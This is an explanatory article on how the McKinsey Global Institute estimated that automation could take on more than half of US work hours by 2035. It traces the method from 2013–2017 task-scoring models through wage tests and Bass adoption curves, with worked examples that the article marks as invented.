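# How McKinsey estimated that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035

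## What the 2035 figure says

Automation is the use of machines and software to do work that people would otherwise do. Economists and consultants have tried for more than a decade to estimate how much paid work it could take over, and how soon. One of the most widely quoted estimates comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. In autumn 2026, the business press summarized the institute's latest estimate for the United States as saying that automation could take on more than half of current work hours by 2035.

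The figure comes from *Workforce in motion: Skills and pathways to future jobs in the United States*, an 82-page report by María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis, which the institute published on 29 September 2026. *Workforce in motion* covers automation but focuses mainly on how people can move from shrinking occupations into growing ones. The first result it presents is that roughly 11 million workers may have to make such a move.

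McKinsey set up the institute in 1990. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) gives its mission as supplying "a fact base to aid decision making" for companies and policy leaders. The institute draws on what the firm's consultants know about regions and industries. Catlin, who directs it, is also a senior partner at McKinsey, which sells companies advice on adopting AI. That commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at how McKinsey built the estimate, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

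### The wording of the headline

The figures in the report's opening summary cover workers, occupations, skills and pay, but not the share of work hours that automation could take on. Most people have seen the hours figure in a journalist's account, such as Estrada's (2026) column in the business magazine Fortune, *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*. Estrada wrote that AI "could automate more than half of U.S ...", and warned in the next sentence that this did not mean half the workforce would disappear.

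The figure is a percentage of the hours that people now work for pay. If hospitals hire more nurses between now and 2035, the percentage does not count the extra nursing hours.

Estrada attributes the automation to AI, but the headline above that sentence correctly uses the broader term, "automation." Ramírez and colleagues define artificial intelligence as the ability of software to perform tasks that traditionally require human intelligence. Their glossary defines automation as the use of technology to perform any work activity that would otherwise require human effort, which includes a sorting machine with no AI in it.

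McKinsey's other two terms for the machines, "agents" and "robots", come from the November 2025 report by Yee and colleagues. An agent is any machine that does nonphysical work, and a robot is any machine that does physical work. AI developers generally use "agent" more narrowly, for a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps and chooses its own actions. McKinsey's definition also includes a plain invoicing program. The McKinsey Global Institute describes older machines of both types as rule-followers, with robots repeating physical routines such as assembling parts and software handling predictable clerical and analytical tasks. AI has made both more autonomous, which has widened the range of work that can be automated.

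Robots matter to the total because much work is physical, and an estimate limited to chatbots and office software would leave that work out. Gioino (2026) reports in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* that physical activities take up 26 percent of White workers' hours in the United States, 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours.

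### Automate, or assist?

Some summaries of the report describe the hours as ones that technology could automate or substantially assist. Counting assisted hours would make "more than half" a much weaker claim, because people still work those hours. For example, a lawyer who spends an hour tidying a memo with a chatbot's help has still worked for an hour.

McKinsey's definitions favor the stronger claim, that the technology performs the activity, and probably explain where the talk of assistance comes from. In November 2026 a sister body, the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, published a follow-up study that applies the September projections to Black, Latino and rural workers. As EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) explains, the study divides automated hours into displacement, which reduces employers' need for labor, and augmentation, which supports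 workers because higher productivity or new activities absorb the time it frees. A machine takes over some work in both cases, so the automated total already includes augmented hours. The phrase "automate or assist" makes them sound like an addition to it.

The follow-up study also allows a rough check by arithmetic. Automation could reduce current US work hours by about 21 percent by 2035, a figure that EconoTimes traces to the September report. Gioino gives the share of automated hours that employers would no longer need people for: 37 percent for White workers, 36 percent for Asian workers, 40 percent for Black workers and 41 percent for Latino workers. The average for the whole workforce has to lie between 36 and 41 percent, and the size of each group puts it near 38. If 21 percent of all hours is 38 percent of the automated hours, then the automated hours come to

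21 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 55 percent of all hours.

Any average between 36 and 41 percent gives a total between 51 and 58 percent. This matches "more than half", as expected if the headline figure counts all automated hours, both displaced and augmented. The 55 percent is derived from rounded numbers, and McKinsey has not published it in this form, so this reading of the headline figure is an inference, though a fairly secure one.

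### Potential, adoption and labor demand

Behind the headline lie three different quantities, and news accounts tend to slide from one to another.

Technical automation potential is the share of work hours that technology could perform, regardless of what it costs or whether anyone uses it. In November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated it at about 57 percent of US hours, counting only technologies already demonstrated, and cautioned that adoption might take decades. Even technical potential is a matter of judgment. *Agents, robots, and us: How AI reshapes work and skills in Europe*, McKinsey's European edition of the same research, gives early and late scenarios for it, both based on what experts think machines can do.

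Automation adoption is the share of work hours that McKinsey expects technology to actually perform by a given year. Ramírez and colleagues describe it as the deployment of AI and other technologies in real activities and workflows, which determines how fully, quickly and broadly employers capture the potential. A machine that exists only in a laboratory, or that costs more than the wages it would save, counts toward potential but not adoption.

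Labor demand is the number of workers employers need. McKinsey counts it in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. Ramírez and colleagues write that automation lowers labor demand, "but not on a one-for-one basis", because an employer who saves an hour of someone's time may well find another use for it.

The 2035 figure is best read as an estimate of adoption, because it has a target year, which a measure of what existing technology could do would not need. EconoTimes also uses the word "adoption" for the share of work that the follow-up study finds to be similar across racial groups. The arithmetic above cannot settle the question alone, because the 57 percent from November 2025 also falls within the range it produces. Adoption in 2035 could come this close to the potential of 2025 because better machines will have raised the potential by then.

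Readers can easily confuse the two. On the web page for an online event about McKinsey's 2025 research, *Agents, robots, and us*, executives were told that existing technologies could automate "more than half of US work hours today". Ten months later, nearly the same words were circulating about 2035, with a different meaning.

Other accounts shift from hours to jobs. Gioino (2026), in an earlier Fortune article, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, opened by saying that AI and automation "will cut demand for about 36 million U.S. jobs". That figure measures labor demand, and Ramírez and colleagues had written "could", not "will". The institute's own people also put hours and jobs side by side. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a commentary written with the McKinsey partner Eric Kutcher, mentions in one sentence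 that automation could take on 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support and that this group faces the largest job losses. A hurried reader could mistake this for a prediction that four in five office jobs will disappear.

### An invented job

Suppose a billing clerk works 40 hours a week, spending 12 hours entering invoices, 10 answering routine customer questions, 6 matching payments to bank records, and 12 on disputes and odd cases nobody has seen before. This example is invented, but some of its numbers are deliberately close to McKinsey's national totals.

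Suppose that by 2035 machines can do everything in the clerk's job except the disputes and odd cases. The technical automation potential is then 28 hours, or 70 percent of the job. The employer buys software for the invoices and the routine questions. The clerk still matches payments, because automating that task would mean replacing the firm's whole accounting system, and the saving is too small to justify it. Adoption is therefore 22 hours, or 55 percent.

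The clerk now has 22 free hours. The employer fills 14 of them with work that used to go undone, such as chasing late payers and checking the software's answers, and has no use for the other 8. Labor demand for this job has fallen by 8 hours in 40, or 20 percent.

| Quantity | Invented job | McKinsey's figure for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technical automation potential | 28 of 40 hours (70%) | about 57% of hours, with the technology of November 2025 |
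| Automation adoption by 2035 | 22 of 40 hours (55%) | more than half of hours |
| Fall in labor demand by 2035 | 8 of 40 hours (20%) | about 21% of hours |

Employers generally avoid keeping every clerk on at four-fifths of full-time hours, so they reduce the number of clerks instead. Five such clerks work 200 hours a week between them, and the employer can do without 40 of those hours, or one full-time equivalent. The department therefore shrinks from five clerks to four. This doesn't necessarily put anyone out of work, because the firm may choose not to replace a clerk who retires rather than dismiss one.

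### Where the hours come from

McKinsey based its estimate on public data about what each occupation involves and how many people work in it, not on observing people at work.

The description of the work comes from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It lists what workers do in each of some 900 occupations and which skills and abilities they need, based on questionnaires to people in the occupation and ratings by trained analysts. It also breaks occupations down into about 2,000 standard work activities. Many of these, such as "process sales transactions", recur across occupations, so a judgment about whether a machine can do an activity applies to every occupation that includes it.

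O*NET does not record how many people hold each job, so McKinsey uses employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's largest survey of occupations collects reports from about 1.1 million workplaces over three years and provides employment and pay figures for around 830 occupations. *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), an earlier McKinsey Global Institute report in the same line of research, used data from O*NET, the bureau and the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that includes questions about hours worked. EconoTimes reports that the 2026 follow-up study also used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which records race and place of residence. Ramírez and colleagues then sort the occupations into 22 broad groups, following the bureau's classification but leaving out the military.

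Combining the two kinds of data gives the number of hours spent on each activity. If 100,000 clerks each work 2,000 hours a year and spend a quarter of their time on invoices, then invoices take up 50 million hours. The number of clerks comes from a survey, but McKinsey has to estimate how each occupation's hours divide among its activities, because O*NET rates how important a task is and how often workers do it, not how long they spend on it. Errors in these estimates affect the national percentage even if the assumptions about AI are correct.

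The hours figure also depends on assumptions about AI. In a footnote to their figure of 11 million workers, Ramírez and colleagues call the results "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". That description applies equally well to the hours figure, which is what McKinsey's model yields for 2035 if machines improve, and employers adopt them, at the pace the base estimate assumes.

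## 2013 to 2017: scoring work activity by activity

When the McKinsey Global Institute started building its model in 2015, the best-known estimate in the field came from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. Frey and Osborne covered 702 occupations and estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerization.

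Frey and Osborne based their estimate on human judgments about 70 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and labeled it 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They also took nine O*NET ratings that describe what was hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They used the ratings and labels to train a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labeled examples and gives each new case a probability. The classifier then estimated the probability of computerization for all 702 occupations. Any occupation at 70 percent or above was classed as high-risk, and everyone who worked in it was counted in that group. The paper set no firm date but suggested that the change might come within a decade or two.

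### Why the unit of analysis matters

Two bookkeepers with the same job title can spend their days differently. One may enter figures alone while the other is on the phone to suppliers half the morning. A method that assigns one probability of automation to the whole occupation does not capture this difference.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), three economists at the ZEW research center in Mannheim, argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that rating whole occupations overstates the danger, because occupations labeled high-risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They estimated that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Their estimate for the United States was also 9 percent.

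They reached it with an international survey of adult skills, which asks workers what they do in their jobs, such as how often they read long documents, persuade people or work in a group. They gave each American in the survey the probability that Frey and Osborne had assigned to that person's occupation. Then they estimated how that probability varied with the tasks people reported, and used the result to calculate a new probability for each person's job. They applied the same relationship to workers in the other countries. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) gives the range, from 6 percent of jobs in Korea to 12 percent in Austria, and links the differences to workplace organization, past investment in automation and workers' education.

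Scoring individual workers instead of whole occupations takes most retail salespeople out of the high-risk group. The Oxford estimate gave the occupation a 92 percent probability of computerization, so every retail salesperson in the country counted as high-risk. But in the survey, only about 4 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact with other people.

The 70 percent cut-off makes the drop larger. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average automation probability of 75 percent. Rating the occupation as a whole puts all 100 at high risk. If jobs are rated individually, and 40 workers have jobs at 90 percent while 60 have jobs at 65 percent, the average is still 75 percent but only 40 workers are above the cut-off. The count falls even though neither the work nor the assessment of what machines can do has changed.

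In a 2017 follow-up, *Revisiting the risk of automation*, the same economists ran both methods on the same American survey data to see how much of the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes from rating occupations instead of individual jobs. Rating occupations put 38 percent of jobs at high risk, and rating individual jobs put 9 percent. So most of the gap comes from what is being rated, and the rest from differences between the data sets.

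The 9 percent estimate also has weaknesses. Arntz and colleagues reused the original probabilities, and with them the 70 labels, so any misjudgment by the Oxford group about what machines could do affects both estimates. Their calculation also used workers' characteristics, such as education, which are weak evidence of whether a machine could do the work. And statistical models of this kind tend to pull predictions toward the middle, which by itself leaves fewer jobs above 70 percent.

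Both estimates count only jobs above a cutoff, which limits their use for estimating work hours. A job just under the cutoff adds nothing to the total, even if a machine could take over much of the working day.

### From occupations to hours

McKinsey switched from classifying jobs to adding up individual work activities. Chui, Manyika and Miremadi published the first results in *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* in November 2015. They wrote that "a focus on occupations is misleading", because very few occupations would be automated in their entirety in the near or medium term. The full version, *A future that works: Automation, employment, and productivity*, by James Manyika, Michael Chui and five colleagues, came out in January 2017 and used the same procedure.

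McKinsey's method starts by splitting about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 work activities, using O*NET's lists. Retail salespeople, for example, greet customers, answer questions about products, demonstrate product features, clean and maintain work areas, and process sales (Kane, 2017).

McKinsey then combined its estimates of time use with the employment figures to get the total hours spent on each activity. An activity that takes up a tenth of the day in a very common job can therefore account for more hours than one that takes up the whole day in a rare job.

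Next came the question of what each activity demands of whoever does it. McKinsey broke this down into 18 capabilities:

| Family | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory | sensory perception |
| Cognitive | recognizing known patterns and categories; generating novel patterns and categories; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimizing and planning; creativity; retrieving information; coordinating with multiple agents; articulating and displaying output |
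| Language | understanding natural language; generating natural language |
| Social and emotional | sensing emotion; reasoning about emotion; producing emotionally appropriate output |
| Physical | fine motor skills and dexterity; gross motor skills; navigation; mobility |

The 2015 article sorts the same 18 capabilities into three broader groups (social, cognitive and physical). Some of the distinctions between capabilities are subtle. For example, navigation means finding a route, while mobility means moving along it, including over stairs and rubble.

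For each activity, McKinsey judged whether it needs a given capability and, if so, at what level of human performance: below the median, at the median, or in the top quartile. Half of people perform better than the median and half worse, and the top quartile is the best quarter. Chui and colleagues adjusted the required level for occupations where the work happens in unpredictable settings. The model therefore treats driving a forklift along marked aisles differently from driving one across a muddy building site, even if O*NET describes the two in similar words.

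McKinsey rated machines on the same scale. The ratings cover "currently demonstrated technologies", defined generously to include any technology, whether on sale or still in a research project, that has shown the performance and reliability needed for at least one of the 18 capabilities. In the 2017 ratings, machines were in the top quartile at retrieving information, optimizing and planning, and gross motor skills. They were below the human median at understanding language, creativity, and all three social and emotional capabilities.

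The last step compares the two sets of ratings. An activity counts as automatable only if technology reaches the required level on every capability the activity needs.

### The rule as a formula

Let the four possible levels be numbers: 0 for "not needed", 1 for below the median, 2 for the median and 3 for the top quartile. For an occupation *o*, an activity *a* and a capability *k*, write

- H(o,a) for the hours that people in the occupation spend on the activity,
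- R(o,a,k) for the level of the capability that the activity requires there,
- M(k) for the level that demonstrated technology has reached.

The scoring rule is then

A(o,a) = 1 if M(k) ≥ R(o,a,k) for all 18 capabilities, and A(o,a) = 0 otherwise.

And the technical automation potential of the whole economy is

P = Σ [H(o,a) × A(o,a)] ÷ Σ H(o,a),

where both sums run over every activity in every occupation. The top of the fraction is the hours that machines could work, and the bottom is all the hours people work now.

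Chui and colleagues say that machines could automate 45 percent of "work activities". Their chart of individual occupations shows that they weight activities by hours, measuring the percentage of time people spend on activities that technology could perform. McKinsey's wording can be misread as meaning 900 items out of a list of 2,000.

### A salesperson's week

The five activities in the next table come from McKinsey, but the hours and required levels are invented. The machine levels follow the 2017 ratings. The table shows one decisive capability for each activity, and machines are assumed to meet the other requirements.

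| Activity | Hours a week | Decisive capability | Level needed | Machine level | Automatable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet customers | 5 | emotional output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer questions about products | 11 | understanding language | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrate product features | 5 | sensing emotion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean and maintain work areas | 8 | gross motor skills | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Process sales | 11 | retrieving information | 2 | 3 | 11 |
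| Total | 40 | | | | 19 |

Nineteen hours out of 40 is 47.5 percent. The hours are invented to roughly match the 47 percent that McKinsey gave for retail salespeople in a 2016 article, *Where machines could replace humans*.

The estimate for an economy adds up the hours across jobs. In a hypothetical town, the workers are 100 such salespeople and 50 childcare workers, all on a 40-hour week. The salespeople work 4,000 hours a week, of which machines could do 1,900. The childcare workers work 2,000, of which machines could do 10 percent, or 200. The town's technical automation potential is therefore 2,100 hours out of 6,000, or 35 percent. A plain average of the two occupations' percentages would give about 29 percent, which is too low because there are twice as many salespeople.

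The Oxford method gives the salesperson's job a 92 percent probability of being automated. The survey method usually leaves the same job out of the high-risk group. McKinsey's method keeps the job but counts a little under half of its hours as automatable. The three methods measure different things, and only McKinsey's results can be added up into a share of work hours.

### What changes when one rating changes

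If engineers improve language understanding from level 1 to level 2, the 11 hours a week the salesperson spends answering questions become automatable all at once. The automatable total rises from 19 hours to 30, or 75 percent of the week. The other two failed activities still can't be automated, because they need other capabilities that machines lack.

Chui and colleagues ran this experiment on the whole US economy. They found that if machines could process and understand natural language as well as the median human, another 13 percent of work activities could be automated, on top of the 45 percent. Given the scoring rule, language must have been the only capability machines lacked for those activities.

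Only 4 percent of US work activities require creativity at the median human level, so machines' weakness in this area prevented very little automation. Sensing emotion was a bigger obstacle, since 29 percent of activities require a median level of it. Chui and colleagues thought both shares were surprisingly low and concluded that automation could free people to do more work that uses these abilities. But the low share for creativity could also mean that keeping machines out of creative work protects few hours.

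The rule also makes the total rise in jumps. A machine can get steadily better at understanding language for years without changing P, as long as it stays below the median. Once it passes the median, a whole block of hours is added to the total. In later versions of the estimate, the potential sometimes rises quickly from one report to the next, and part of such a rise can come from gradual improvement over many years.

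### The 2017 results

In November 2015, McKinsey first estimated that 45 percent of the activities people do for pay in the United States could be automated, representing about $2 trillion in annual wages. The full report, in January 2017, gave 46 percent for the United States and 49 percent for the world. The global share corresponds to almost $16 trillion in wages and about 1.1 billion workers.

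The world figure is less reliable than the American one. It draws on 46 countries with about 80 percent of the world's labor force, but no other country had a database as detailed as O*NET, so the model mostly describes foreign occupations using data on what Americans in them do. The model accounts for differences in which occupations people hold in each country, but it includes much less information about how work within the same occupation differs. A shop assistant in rural India, for example, may do very different work from one in Ohio with the same occupational code.

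In both versions, fewer than 5 percent of occupations could be automated completely, sewing machine operators among them. But in about 60 percent of occupations, machines could take over at least 30 percent of the activities. Kane shows the full spread for 820 occupations. More than half the work is automatable in roughly four occupations out of ten, and more than 70 percent is automatable in about a quarter. The automatable share changes gradually from one occupation to the next, with no obvious break, which is a good argument against sorting jobs into "automatable" and "not automatable".

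These shares are percentages of occupations, so an occupation with 2,000 workers counts as much as one with two million. Journalists have often misread "fewer than 5 percent of occupations" as "fewer than 5 percent of workers".

McKinsey's 46 percent for the United States and Oxford's 47 percent measure different things, though their coincidental closeness makes them seem to confirm each other. McKinsey's figure is the share of work hours that technology could perform, while Oxford's is the share of workers in occupations that a classifier rated likely to be automated. McKinsey estimated that almost none of those occupations could be automated completely with the technology of the day.

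In their 2015 results, Chui and colleagues found a statistically significant but loose link between an occupation's hourly wage and the share of its time that machines could take over. This went against the usual expectation that automation is a problem for people in low-wage jobs. A straight-line relationship with pay accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between occupations (r² = 0.19). Machines could take over activities that fill more than 20 percent of a chief executive's time, such as reviewing status reports and preparing staff assignments. The share was very small for home health aides and landscapers, who earn much less.

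### How good are the time estimates?

The formula uses hours, but O*NET records only frequency, on a scale from once a year or less to hourly or more, and not duration. A nurse may spend two minutes checking a monitor every hour and forty minutes writing up a discharge once a day. Anyone using the formula has to convert the frequencies into time shares, and different sensible methods will give different answers.

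Moving five hours of the salesperson's week from processing sales to answering questions lowers the automation potential from 47.5 percent to 35 percent. Errors in the time estimates alone can therefore throw off one occupation's figure by ten points or more.

McKinsey's answer, in effect, is that it used the best public data available and reports mostly totals. Totals are safer because errors in both directions largely cancel when 800 occupations are added together, but errors that all go the same way remain. Routine tasks are the ones people do most often and machines do best. If converting frequency to time gives too many hours to frequent tasks, the national figure will be too high, no matter how many occupations are added. Nobody outside McKinsey has the material to tell whether this happened.

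### Who decides what a machine can do?

The ratings are judgments. Rating about 2,000 activities on 18 capabilities takes some 36,000 scores, too many for a panel to debate one by one, and McKinsey used a machine-learning algorithm alongside its experts. Chui and colleagues give "expert interviews" and McKinsey's own analysis as the source of the scheme. Frey and Osborne printed a probability for every occupation in an appendix, so readers could look up and dispute the figure for their own job. McKinsey published results for occupations and industries but not the full set of scores, so outsiders can't recalculate the totals.

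McKinsey defends the ratings by saying they are based on performance already demonstrated, not guesses about future machines. The 2015 article gives examples. Quill, a program from Narrative Science, turned data into written reports that readers would take for human work. Amazon's Kiva robots filled warehouse orders about four times faster than the company's previous system. IBM's Watson could draw on the medical literature to suggest treatments for specific ailments.

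Some of the examples have held up better than others. Warehouse robots spread, and software now writes far better than Quill did. But Watson disappointed many of the hospitals that tried it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health business. A demonstration shows only that a machine can do something under the conditions of the demonstration. The definition also requires reliability, which is hard to judge from a research project, and the model does not score it separately.

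The scale is coarse. Its highest level is the top quartile, or one person in four. A brain surgeon and a good watch repairer would both get the top score for dexterity, and so would a machine that matched only the watch repairer. This makes little difference for most work hours, since most activities require ordinary skill, but for expert work it can make machines look more capable than they are.

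Later revisions show how much the estimates depend on the ratings. McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* reports that the automation potential of one type of work, applying expertise, rose by 34 percentage points in a single year after McKinsey re-rated the technology to include generative AI. Revising the estimate was reasonable because the technology really had changed, but an estimate that can move this far when re-rated should not be quoted to the nearest percentage point.

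### All or nothing

The scoring rule counts either all of an activity's hours as automatable or none of them, but machines often do part of an activity. By 2015 lawyers were already using text-mining software to find the relevant documents among the thousands in a lawsuit, while legal staff reviewed the ones it picked out. If the review needs judgment beyond what machines can manage, the rule scores the whole activity as zero. The model then underestimates how much work can be automated, because the software has saved the firm many hours.

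Splitting the work more finely would help, with one activity for finding documents and another for judging them. But O*NET's list limits how finely the work can be split, because its two thousand activities have to cover everything that everyone in the economy does.

The opposite error is probably more serious, and it comes from the definition of demonstrated technology. A technology has to master only one of the 18 capabilities to count, and the rule checks each capability separately against the best machine available for it. So an activity that needs dexterity, navigation and language can pass if one laboratory has a dexterous arm, a second has a vehicle that can navigate, and a third has a program that understands speech. It can pass even if nobody has built a single machine with all three capabilities, although combining them is often the hard part.

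Automating one activity can also create new work around the others, which the sum doesn't include. In a shop, a salesperson answers a question while showing the product and then rings up the sale, in one conversation. If a machine takes over only the payment, someone has to direct the customer to it, and someone has to step in when the card fails. O*NET doesn't list this work because nobody did it before.

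Chui and colleagues recognize this problem. They argue that the gains come when companies redesign whole processes and redefine jobs. For example, an emergency room could automate much of its diagnosis and merge it with triage, leaving doctors to concentrate on the most acute or unusual cases. The 2017 model still calculated technical potential as the sum of separate activities, but its adoption curve included the years needed to combine capabilities into working systems. Yee and colleagues, writing ten years after Chui and colleagues, said that their analysis considers how AI will transform entire workflows, whereas the earlier studies examined individual activities.

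## 2017: adding the pace of adoption

The 46 percent in *A future that works* measures technical potential, so it has no date. Manyika, Chui and their colleagues included a second model in the same report to estimate when machines would take over the work. It takes each work activity through four stages: technology reaches the capability levels that the activity requires, engineers build a product that combines those capabilities, the product becomes cheaper than the people who do the work, and employers adopt it, a few at first and most later.

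### From capability to product

For activities that machines could not yet do, McKinsey estimated when machines would reach the required level on each capability they lacked. It asked experts in companies and universities, and looked at how fast each technology had been improving. Each estimate had an early and a late year. For example, McKinsey thought machines might understand natural language as well as the median person in 2027 at the earliest.

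The first stage ends for an activity once machines reach the required level in every capability it needs. If they reach that level in dexterity in 2025 and in language understanding in 2035, the stage ends in 2035, and faster progress on dexterity makes no difference. The model is therefore sensitive to a few dates. In the 2015 results, language understanding was the only missing capability for 13 percent of US work activities, so a ten-year error in its date would move the end of the first stage by ten years for all of them.

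In the second stage, developers combine capabilities from separate machines into a product that employers can buy. McKinsey estimated how long this would take from the development times of comparable products. Physical machines generally take longer than software, because developers have to build them, test them for safety and adapt them to different sites. For example, several driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert in 2005, but the first fully driverless taxi service open to the general public, Waymo's in Phoenix, didn't start until 2020.

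### The wage test

McKinsey assumed that once a working product exists, adoption starts when having a machine do an activity costs no more than the wages of the people who do it now. Adoption of the same machine therefore starts earlier in occupations and countries where wages are higher.

Costs fall over time in the model. Hardware gets cheaper as manufacturers learn to make it in quantity, and software gets cheaper as developers spread their costs over more customers. Physical machines usually start out more expensive than software because every workplace needs its own, whereas another copy of a program costs very little.

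Suppose a machine costs C for each hour of human work it replaces when it first goes on sale, and the cost falls by a fraction d every year. It reaches the wage W after

n = ln(C ÷ W) ÷ [−ln(1 − d)] years.

If C is already at or below W, there is no wait.

The test is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out several things that affect real purchases, including scale. A machine that costs $60,000 a year to own costs $30 an hour in a factory that needs 2,000 hours of the activity a year, and $120 an hour in a workshop that needs 500. Small employers may therefore wait much longer to automate than the average cost suggests.

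McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a follow-up from December 2017, acknowledges that some machines outperform people, and that companies may adopt them for that reason as well as to save on wages. Automation would then arrive sooner than the model predicts, particularly in low-wage countries and low-paid work. The follow-up also does not model how pay in an occupation responds to supply and demand. If machines push down packers' wages, for example, employers have less reason to buy the next machine.

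### The S-curve

The last stage, adoption, begins once a machine passes the wage test. Some employers try new products early, many wait to see how others get on, and a few hold out for years. The share of employers that have adopted the machine therefore follows a stretched S-shaped curve over time.

McKinsey used a standard formula for this curve, the Bass model, which the marketing analyst Frank Bass devised in 1969. It has two parameters. As the computing magazine Communications of the ACM explains them, p is the rate at which early adopters take up a product spontaneously, and q is the rate at which the majority follows by imitation. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the share grows at the rate

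dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor (1 − F) is the share who have yet to adopt. At the start F is close to zero, so growth depends almost entirely on p and is slow. As F rises, imitation speeds it up. Near the end few holdouts remain, and growth slows again. Starting from zero adopters, the share after t years is

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] ÷ [1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)].

The formula gives the shape of the curve but not its speed, so McKinsey looked at 25 earlier technologies, including airbags, television sets, cell phones, MRI scanners, coronary stents and online airline booking. They took about 8 to 28 years to go from commercial availability to 90 percent adoption. The next table uses illustrative values of p and q that make one curve match the fast end of this range and the other match the slow end.

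| Years since adoption began | Fast curve (p = 0.02, q = 0.70) | Slow curve (p = 0.011, q = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 90% | 17% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 51% |
| 28 | almost 100% | 91% |

The two curves differ by only five percentage points after two years but by more than 70 after eight. Early sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast the rest of the market will follow.

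To get a figure for the whole economy, the model adds up the activities. Let T(o,a) be the year when adoption starts for an activity *a* in an occupation *o*, with H(o,a) the hours spent on it, as before. The automated share of work hours in year t is then

S(t) = Σ [H(o,a) × F(t − T(o,a))] ÷ Σ H(o,a),

with F equal to zero before adoption starts. This is the formula for technical automation potential with one change: instead of counting an activity's hours as all or nothing, it counts the fraction that employers have automated so far. Activities start in different years, so the curve for the economy rises more gradually than the curve for any single activity.

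### One activity at two wages

In an example with invented numbers, people who pack goods into boxes earn $30 an hour in one place and $12 in another. Machines reach the necessary dexterity and perception in 2025, and engineers then need five years to build a reliable packing robot. When it goes on sale, it costs $40 for each hour of work it replaces. That cost falls by 8 percent a year, while wages stay the same.

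| Stage | At $30 an hour | At $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have the necessary capabilities | 2025 | 2025 |
| A packing robot goes on sale | 2030 | 2030 |
| The robot costs less than the wage | 2034 | 2045 |
| Robots do half the packing, fast curve | 2039 | 2050 |
| Robots do half the packing, slow curve | 2050 | 2061 |

The first two dates are the same at both wages, because the technology doesn't depend on what packers earn. After four years on sale, the robot costs $28.66 an hour, and employers who pay $30 start buying it. Employers who pay $12 start after fifteen years, when it costs $11.45. On the fast curve, robots do about two-thirds of the packing in 2040 where the wage is $30 and none where it is $12.

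The 11-year gap doesn't depend on the robot's starting price, as long as that price is above both wages. It depends on how far apart the wages are and how fast the cost falls:

ln(30 ÷ 12) ÷ [−ln(0.92)] ≈ 11 years.

If the cost fell by 30 percent a year, the gap would shrink to about two and a half years. If the product were a program that initially cost $5 per hour of work replaced, it would pass the test at both wages on its first day, so there would be no gap. The wage test therefore has a large effect on when employers adopt expensive robots and a much smaller one on when they adopt cheap software.

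### Half of the world's work by 2055

Manyika and colleagues ran the model twice for the whole world, once with early dates and fast adoption and once with late dates and slow adoption. They concluded that machines could be doing half of the work activities of 2017 by about 2055, but that this could happen as early as around 2035 or as late as around 2075. The 2026 headline also gives 2035, but it covers only the United States, where high wages bring adoption forward.

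McKinsey put the world's technical automation potential at 49 percent in 2017, so automation would have almost reached the halfway point that year if employers could have installed every demonstrated technology immediately. Nearly all of the 38-year wait in the central estimate therefore comes from the last three stages, in which companies develop products, reduce their cost and persuade employers to use them. Better machines could shorten the wait by adding more activities that can be automated cheaply, but a laboratory breakthrough would still have to go through the same three stages.

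### The United States in 2030

*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* applied the adoption model to 46 countries and a nearer date, 2030. In the US, machines would take over 23 percent of work hours between 2016 and 2030 at the midpoint between the earliest and latest scenarios, and 44 percent in the earliest. Since the midpoint is the average of the two, the figure for the latest scenario must have been close to zero.

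The McKinsey Global Institute gave a global range of almost zero to 30 percent, with a midpoint of 15 percent. The wage test partly explains the differences between the country midpoints, which were 9 percent in India, 16 percent in China, 24 percent in Germany and 26 percent in Japan. Japan's technical potential is also higher than that of the United States because it has more manufacturing and its factories have a larger share of production jobs that machines can do.

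In these projections, two obstacles slow the automation of jobs such as gardening and caring for children or the elderly. The surroundings are unpredictable, which makes the work hard for machines, and the pay is often low, which makes replacing workers less worthwhile. Technical potential reflects only the first obstacle, so taking wages into account pushes the projected automation of these jobs further into the future.

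The December report usually calls these hours "displaced" because it assumes that every automated hour removes an hour of work for an employee. In the 2026 estimate's terms, they are automated hours, so the 23 percent is comparable to the "more than half" for 2035, not to the 21 percent fall in labor demand.

### Does software follow the same curve?

Most of the technologies McKinsey used for calibration were physical products. Airbags could spread only as fast as people replaced their cars, and MRI scanners needed specially built rooms and trained operators. An employer can start using an AI program over an existing internet connection within minutes, and the developer can improve it for every customer at once. This suggests that AI sold as software should reach its first users faster than most of the 25 technologies did.

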